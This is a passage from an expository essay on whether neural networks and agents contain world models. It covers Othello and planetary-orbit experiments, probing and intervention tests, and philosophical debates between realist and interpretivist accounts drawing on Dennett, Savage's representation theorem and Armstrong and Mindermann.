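The training method also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a network trained on the random-walk data also learned to predict its own next inner state. This network and the ordinary ones in the comparison all scored 100 percent on legal next turns, but the map drawn from its directions was more consistent with the real map than theirs were.

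### From orbits to forces

A physicist who knows Newton's laws can apply them to new problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for a similar ability by retraining a network on a small amount of data for a new task and examining how it generalizes.

In the ring, we could paint each room red or green at random, give the network 100 logs with the colours of their final rooms, and have it predict the final room's colour for other logs. We would repeat this with many random colourings. If the network generalizes by room, its predictions for two logs will always match when the logs end in the same room, and will match only by chance when they end in different rooms.

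Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. Under Newton's laws, these orbits depend on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, so the researchers retrained the network on 100 small datasets whose answers depended only on those quantities. The retrained network often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

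They also retrained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. For a comparison learner that was given the true physical state, the program found Newton's law every time. The network therefore behaved as if it had a collection of separate rules, although one short law would have been enough.

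In a related result for Othello, a network of the same type as the original one, trained on the game, scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that had never seen Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on the game had not taught the first network to generalize by board. The networks tended to group together different boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers retrained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves.

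This grouping suits the original task. A network that can look back over the whole game before each prediction only needs to work out which moves are legal now, and can start again at the next move. The grouping is consistent with the 2022 experiment, which showed that the network used information about the board for the task it was trained on. The retraining test measures what the network reuses for other tasks.

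*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with orbits to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a linear map from the network's representations of the bins to their positions had an R² of only 0.86, so a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds in those representations. Liu and colleagues instead gave a network the coordinates as numbers and added noise during training, which kept small errors from growing.

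What this network learned depended on how many past positions it could see. When it saw two, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. When it saw 100, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the probes recovered the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998. The two-position method resembles Newton's, which calculates motion from forces, and the 100-position method resembles Kepler's, which describes orbits as ellipses. The network also made better predictions with 100 positions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

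An ellipse is a compact, accurate and task-relevant model of an undisturbed planet's orbit. An intervention would distinguish it from the Newtonian model. If a collision pushed the planet into a new orbit, a network that fits one ellipse to all the positions would make errors because of the old ones, whereas a network that calculates motion from forces would need only the two latest positions. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Their evidence for both models comes from probes, which don't show whether either network uses the quantities they found.

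### Which requirements the tests measure

| Test | Causal abstraction | Algorithmic efficiency | Task relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | match between inner states and the world | only the cost of reading the state | not tested |
| Changing the activity | output after the changes tried | only the cost of reading the state | tested for the original task |
| Comparing continuations | results of sequences of moves | not tested | tested through detours |
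| Retraining on little data | grouping by true state | partly tested | tested for new tasks |

Comparing continuations comes closest to testing a predictive model, because the network has to predict which moves will be possible after moves that nobody has made. A complete lookup table would also pass, but it would do badly after retraining, because training it on the colour for one log would not change its output for another log that ends in the same room. A network that generalizes by room must use some of the same parts for both logs. None of the tests directly measures a model's length, memory or running time.

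These tests all require researchers to know the true states of the world, so the experiments use board games, street maps and simulated planets. The 2026 studies have changed how we should read the earlier results, but they mostly concern small networks or old language models, so they provide little direct evidence about the largest systems now in use.

### Do intervention tests assume their conclusion?

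Researchers often treat changing a network's activity as the strongest test, but Richens and colleagues object that it risks circular reasoning. To pass, an agent must respond to a change in its inner state as it should respond to the corresponding change in the world. According to the theorem by Richens and Everitt, an agent that responds well to enough changes in its environment must have a causal model. Richens and colleagues therefore say that requiring such responses is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model".

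Researchers who use these tests can reply that they observe the responses rather than assume them. The Othello network could have kept making 2.68 errors per altered board, and a robot with an unused simulator would fail the test. An argument isn't circular just because its evidence implies its conclusion, if the evidence could have turned out otherwise. The theorem by Richens and colleagues has the same form, since it derives a model from an agent's success at many goals, and whether the agent succeeds has to be observed.

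Passing the test also shows less than the objection suggests. A robot that uses a register to follow the charger policy would pass, because overwriting the register with a different room always produces the right move for that room. But following the policy involves no prediction, so the test would show only that the robot uses a state model.

The objection is stronger when researchers choose the map g because it makes the interventions succeed. Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible map can then supply the algorithm itself, even for a random network. Richens and colleagues similarly argue that probes can leave it unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or both. The Othello experiment largely avoids this problem because Li and colleagues trained their probes only to recognize boards from ordinary games, without rewarding them for making the network choose the right moves.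 They then tested interventions, including some that changed the represented board to one that no game could produce.

Researchers still have to decide which states to look for. Li and colleagues would have found little if they had used only linear probes for black and white discs, although the network linearly encoded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Vafa and colleagues and Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their work on orbits. A failed test can therefore count against one proposed model, but the network may contain another that nobody has tested for.

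## Is the model in the agent or in the description of it?

Researchers who test a network for a world model choose which states to look for and which functions to allow for decoding them. The network may have had the model all along, or it may count as having one partly because of those choices.

Realists hold that an agent has a model if its own mechanisms contain and use one, regardless of who observes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a strong realist view of beliefs. According to Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, Fodor took them to be things in the head, like cells or viruses. Interpretivists hold that a model is something an observer attributes to a system, and that only the patterns that permit the attribution belong to the system itself. Virgo and colleagues take this position, and say that the model belongs "as much to the observer" as to the system.

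Some models need an observer. *Heads or Tails* (2025) defines simulation partly in terms of an observer, who has a causal model of the thing simulated and a way of describing its states to the simulator. This definition suits a weather simulation, which a forecaster sets up and reads. But when a model is inside an agent, the rest of the agent reads it, and a realist can say that the model's connections to the rest of the agent determine what its states stand for.

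### When a pattern is real

Dennett calls his view of beliefs mild realism, and it applies equally well to models. His simplest example is a printed frame of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. The rule is much shorter, and it remains useful if the printer makes mistakes, because the exceptions can be listed after it. Nine wrong dots add about 90 bits. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the rule saves nothing. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

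A more elaborate example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a chess computer in a grid of roughly 10^13 cells. Anyone who knew the grid was a chess computer could predict its future by looking for a good chess move, which is far easier than updating trillions of cells. The whole grid is visible, but an observer will see the pattern only if they think of chess.

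We can apply the same test to the robot in the twelve-room ring. Suppose someone gives it a series of destinations and records 1,000 of its moves. Listing every move takes about 1,585 bits. We could instead say that the robot knows the layout and takes the shortest route, and list only the exceptions. If one move in twenty is an exception, that list takes about 336 bits. If the robot moved at random, no description would be shorter than the full list on average.

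Efficiency thus becomes a test of whether a pattern is real. But this test concerns the efficiency of the observer's description, whereas the requirement of algorithmic efficiency concerns the resources the agent itself uses. The same short description fits both a robot that plans with the 36-entry table of results and one that looks up a stored move for each room and destination, although only the first contains a predictive model.

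Dennett accepts this kind of consequence. He shows that two different printing processes can produce nearly the same stripes, and argues that it can be rational to ignore the difference between them and use the simplest description. An animal can follow a wise rule without containing a statement of it, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing them.

A realist could still apply Dennett's test to compression done by the agent. Gładziejewski (2025) argues in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* that people learn and update their internal models by extracting real patterns from sensory data, in which case the agent does the compressing. Unlike the robot with stored moves, the planning robot has compressed the layout of the ring into 36 entries.

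### What the observer chooses

According to Virgo and colleagues, an observer chooses where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how to interpret it as doing so.

Where we draw the boundary between agent and environment can determine whether the agent's model is correct. Suppose the wires to a robot's wheels are crossed, so that the command "clockwise" moves the robot anticlockwise. If the wheels are part of the agent, its table of moves is correct but it carries out its decisions badly. If the wheels are part of the environment, the table is wrong about what the agent's commands do.

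The second choice, the goal, is easy to justify for a robot because its designer can say what the robot is for. Virgo and colleagues say that an organism's goal may be a fiction that stands in for a hypothesis about how the organism evolved. The third choice covers cases such as the robot that stays within two rooms of the charger, where "1" in the robot's register can stand for one room or for four.

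Virgo and colleagues suggest some ways to reduce this freedom. One could study every possible boundary, goal and interpretation together, so that nobody has to choose, but the results would include the doorstop's trivial model along with the detective's. One could instead score the choices, perhaps by Dennett's saving in length, but someone would then have to choose the score. Biology may offer a less arbitrary answer by defining success as the system's continued existence. This works well for a bacterium but not for a chess program, which does nothing to keep itself in existence.

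### Reading beliefs from choices

Decision theorists have a more systematic way to attribute beliefs. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known representation theorem. It treats an act f as a function that gives a consequence f(s) for each possible state s of the world. If someone's preferences among acts meet certain conditions of consistency, there are a probability p and a utility u such that the person likes f at least as much as g exactly when

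Σ p(s) u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s) u(g(s)).

An observer who knows the preferences can therefore describe the person as having the beliefs p and the desires u.

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) extends this to beliefs about causes, using preferences among interventions. Suppose the robot is charging in room 0 while the bell rings. We let it choose between only muffling the bell and muffling the bell while holding the charging current on. If it is indifferent, we can interpret it as believing that charging would continue anyway. If it prefers the second option, it seems to believe that muffling the bell would stop the charging.

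Their theorem requires preferences to fit together as such beliefs would. For example, setting a variable to the value it already has must change nothing, and the causal links must not form a loop. If the preferences meet all the conditions, a causal model, a probability distribution over the background variables and a utility together reproduce them. The model need not be unique, since a robot with no interest in charging would be indifferent in the example whatever it believed about the bell. Halpern and Piermont prove that the model is unique, for all situations the agent treats as possible, exactly when the agent's preferences always single out one result for each intervention. Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, gives different conditions under which preferences determine a unique causal graph.

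Even Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which state the world is in. Suppose robot A thinks it will get through the slippery doorway with probability 0.7, and values an hour of charging at 1 whether it gets through or not. Robot B thinks the probability is 0.5, but values an hour of charging at 1.4 if it gets through and 0.6 if it doesn't. For both robots, probability times value is 0.7 for an hour of charging after getting through and 0.3 for an hour after slipping back. If B's values for everything else differ from A's by the same factors, the two robots will make the same choice between any two bets on the doorway.

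*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* uses such cases to separate realists about degrees of belief from constructivists, who treat probabilities as a way of describing preferences. A constructivist sees no meaningful difference between robots A and B, while a realist can say that they have different beliefs. But realists don't have to treat every difference in the numbers as a difference in belief, since multiplying all the probabilities by ten may be like changing from metres to decimetres. Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) had shown that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that don't obey the laws of probability, if one changes the rule for combining them with utilities.

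The theorems also apply to systems that have learned nothing. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to assign a world model and a utility function even to a policy that chooses purely at random. We could say that a randomly moving robot has a perfect map of the ring and doesn't care where it goes, or that it thinks every move leads to room 7. Both descriptions fail Dennett's test because neither shortens the record of the robot's moves. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, conclude more generally that we cannot learn from such theorems what degrees of belief and utilities are.

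### What a wrong model is a model of

Savage's probabilities belong to the agent and may be badly wrong about the world. By contrast, the main theorem of Richens and colleagues recovers the true transition function, because it assumes that the agent really succeeds at its goals. They also describe a version for subjective models. It assumes only that the agent would do well if its own model M were true:

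P_M(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible P_M(success).

The same procedure then returns M. Suppose the robot gets through the slippery doorway with probability 0.7, but the probability in its model is 0.3. When we ask the robot to bet on ten attempts, it switches to "at most k successes" at k = 3 instead of k = 7, and we recover 0.3. However, this version assumes that the agent has a model, while the original theorem derives that from the agent's success.

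A robot that correctly expects seven successes, but confuses "success" with "failure" in our instructions, would also switch at k = 3. So we can't tell from the answers alone whether a robot has a false model or has misunderstood the question.

It is also unclear what a wrong model is about. Suppose we move the robot, with its 36-entry table, to a ring of thirteen rooms, numbered 0 to 12. In the table, going clockwise from room 11 still leads to room 0. We could call the table a correct model of the old building or an incorrect model of the new one. Virgo and colleagues would allow either, just as an observer can interpret the thermostat as a model of a building it isn't in. If the robot then reads "12" on a wall, no state of the twelve-room model fits the observation, so their consistency test doesn't restrict what the robot may believe next.

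Accounts that derive content from use offer a way to decide which building the table describes. If the table's function is to guide the robot through whatever building it is in, the table is false in the new ring, as a bee's dance is false when the other bees find no nectar. But the table's 36 entries don't specify the building, so a realist who wants to explain error must look beyond the table to its history and use.

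### Two interpretations of one agent

Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well. When they disagree, sometimes one is right and sometimes the other. Neither can find a pattern in their own failures that would improve their interpretation, so each treats the failures as noise. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs Ella really has.

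A robot can be just as ambiguous. Suppose it always wants to reach the charger in room 0. From rooms 1 to 6 it goes anticlockwise, but from rooms 7 to 11 it goes clockwise on about half its trips and anticlockwise, the long way round, on the others. Jones says it believes the passage between rooms 11 and 0 is open, while Brown says it believes there is a wall there. Both predict every trip from rooms 1 to 6 and about half of those from rooms 7 to 11, and their descriptions are equally short.

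Suppose an engineer opens the robot and finds two tables, one with the wall and one without, and a circuit that picks one at random before each trip. A realist would say this settles the matter and both observers were wrong. If the engineer had found only a list of stored routes, the realist would say the robot had no predictive model at all.

Dennett would accept the engineer's finding. He agrees that a close look at the moments before Ella acts might show what she is about to do, but he says this means replacing the description in terms of beliefs with one in terms of mechanisms, which predicts more but takes far more work to use. Brown and Jones could keep their interpretations and accept the errors, which is reasonable if they only want predictions that take little work. If they want to know whether the robot contains a model of a wall, they have to rely on the engineer's finding rather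 than their track records.

The realist's answer also depends on interpretation, because the engineer has to decide that a certain entry stands for the passage. But the engineer has less freedom than someone interpreting Putnam's rock, because changing that entry changes the routes that cross the passage, and the planner reads the entry in one step.

### A good model and a bad planner

An agent may also have an accurate model but use it badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little behaviour reveals in such cases. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. They assume that the observer knows both the environment and the agent's policy perfectly. The charger policy still has several explanations:

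| What the robot wants | How its planner works |
|---|---|
| To reach the charger | Finds the best route |
| To avoid the charger | Always does the worst thing for its own goal |
| To make the listed move in each room | Takes whichever move is rewarded at once |
| Nothing | Follows the list whatever the robot wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation is often not the right one. Any explanation must contain enough information to produce the policy, and the last two rows add almost nothing to that minimum. The second row is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses both the goal and the planner. These results assume a reasonable language for measuring simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the agent that observation alone cannot supply.

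Their result is a problem for using Dennett's test to find out what is inside an agent. A short description may show that the behaviour has a real pattern, but not how to divide that pattern between goals and planning. If the observer doesn't know the agent's world model either, even more explanations are possible.

Suppose one robot has the correct 36-entry table but looks only two moves ahead, and wanders at random when its destination is farther away. Another has a perfect planner, but its table covers only the rooms within two steps of the charger. If the charger is the only destination, the two robots behave alike. A trip from room 6 to room 7 would distinguish them. Giving the first robot a better planner would too, because it could then immediately find its way everywhere without learning anything new about the ring.

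A realist can explain this by saying that the robot had a model of the whole ring all along. An interpretivist can reply that the results of repairs are also data, and that "it has a complete table" is a short way to describe them. Once both sides take such data into account, they will often attribute the same models and disagree only about what the attribution means.

### Which facts would decide

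More behavioural evidence of the same kind would not decide between the two positions, because interpretivists also expect successful agents to behave as if they had models. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model guides the agent, and still derive limits on how well the agent's behaviour alone can predict what it will do in new environments.

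Finding that independently trained systems develop similar internal structures would also do little to settle whether the model is in the agent. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) discusses a different kind of realism, on which the world has one structure that doesn't depend on any observer, and good models converge on it. Pragmatists explain the similarity by similar needs. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is and what it can do about it, not where every particle is. This dispute is about what models represent, so someone could hold that the tiger's brain really contains a model and that the model represents only what matters to tigers.

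We can test the stronger claims by looking inside agents. Fodor's view requires structures in the brain that show the pattern of beliefs more clearly than behaviour does, and neuroscience could fail to find any. If changing one entry in a robot's memory altered all and only the plans that depended on it, that would be good evidence for realism about the robot's model. The experiments on the Othello network provide this kind of evidence for a state model. If engineers found no such structure in a robot, but "it knows the layout" still described the robot accurately, only an interpretivist could still say that it had a predictive model.

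Two interpretations might still fit equally well after researchers had tested every goal, repair and internal change. Dennett discusses two people who attribute different programs to the same machine. They agree about everything it will do, but disagree about which outputs are errors. He says there is no answer to which program it is really running. A realist could insist that one of the two people must be right, but no experiment on the machine would show which.
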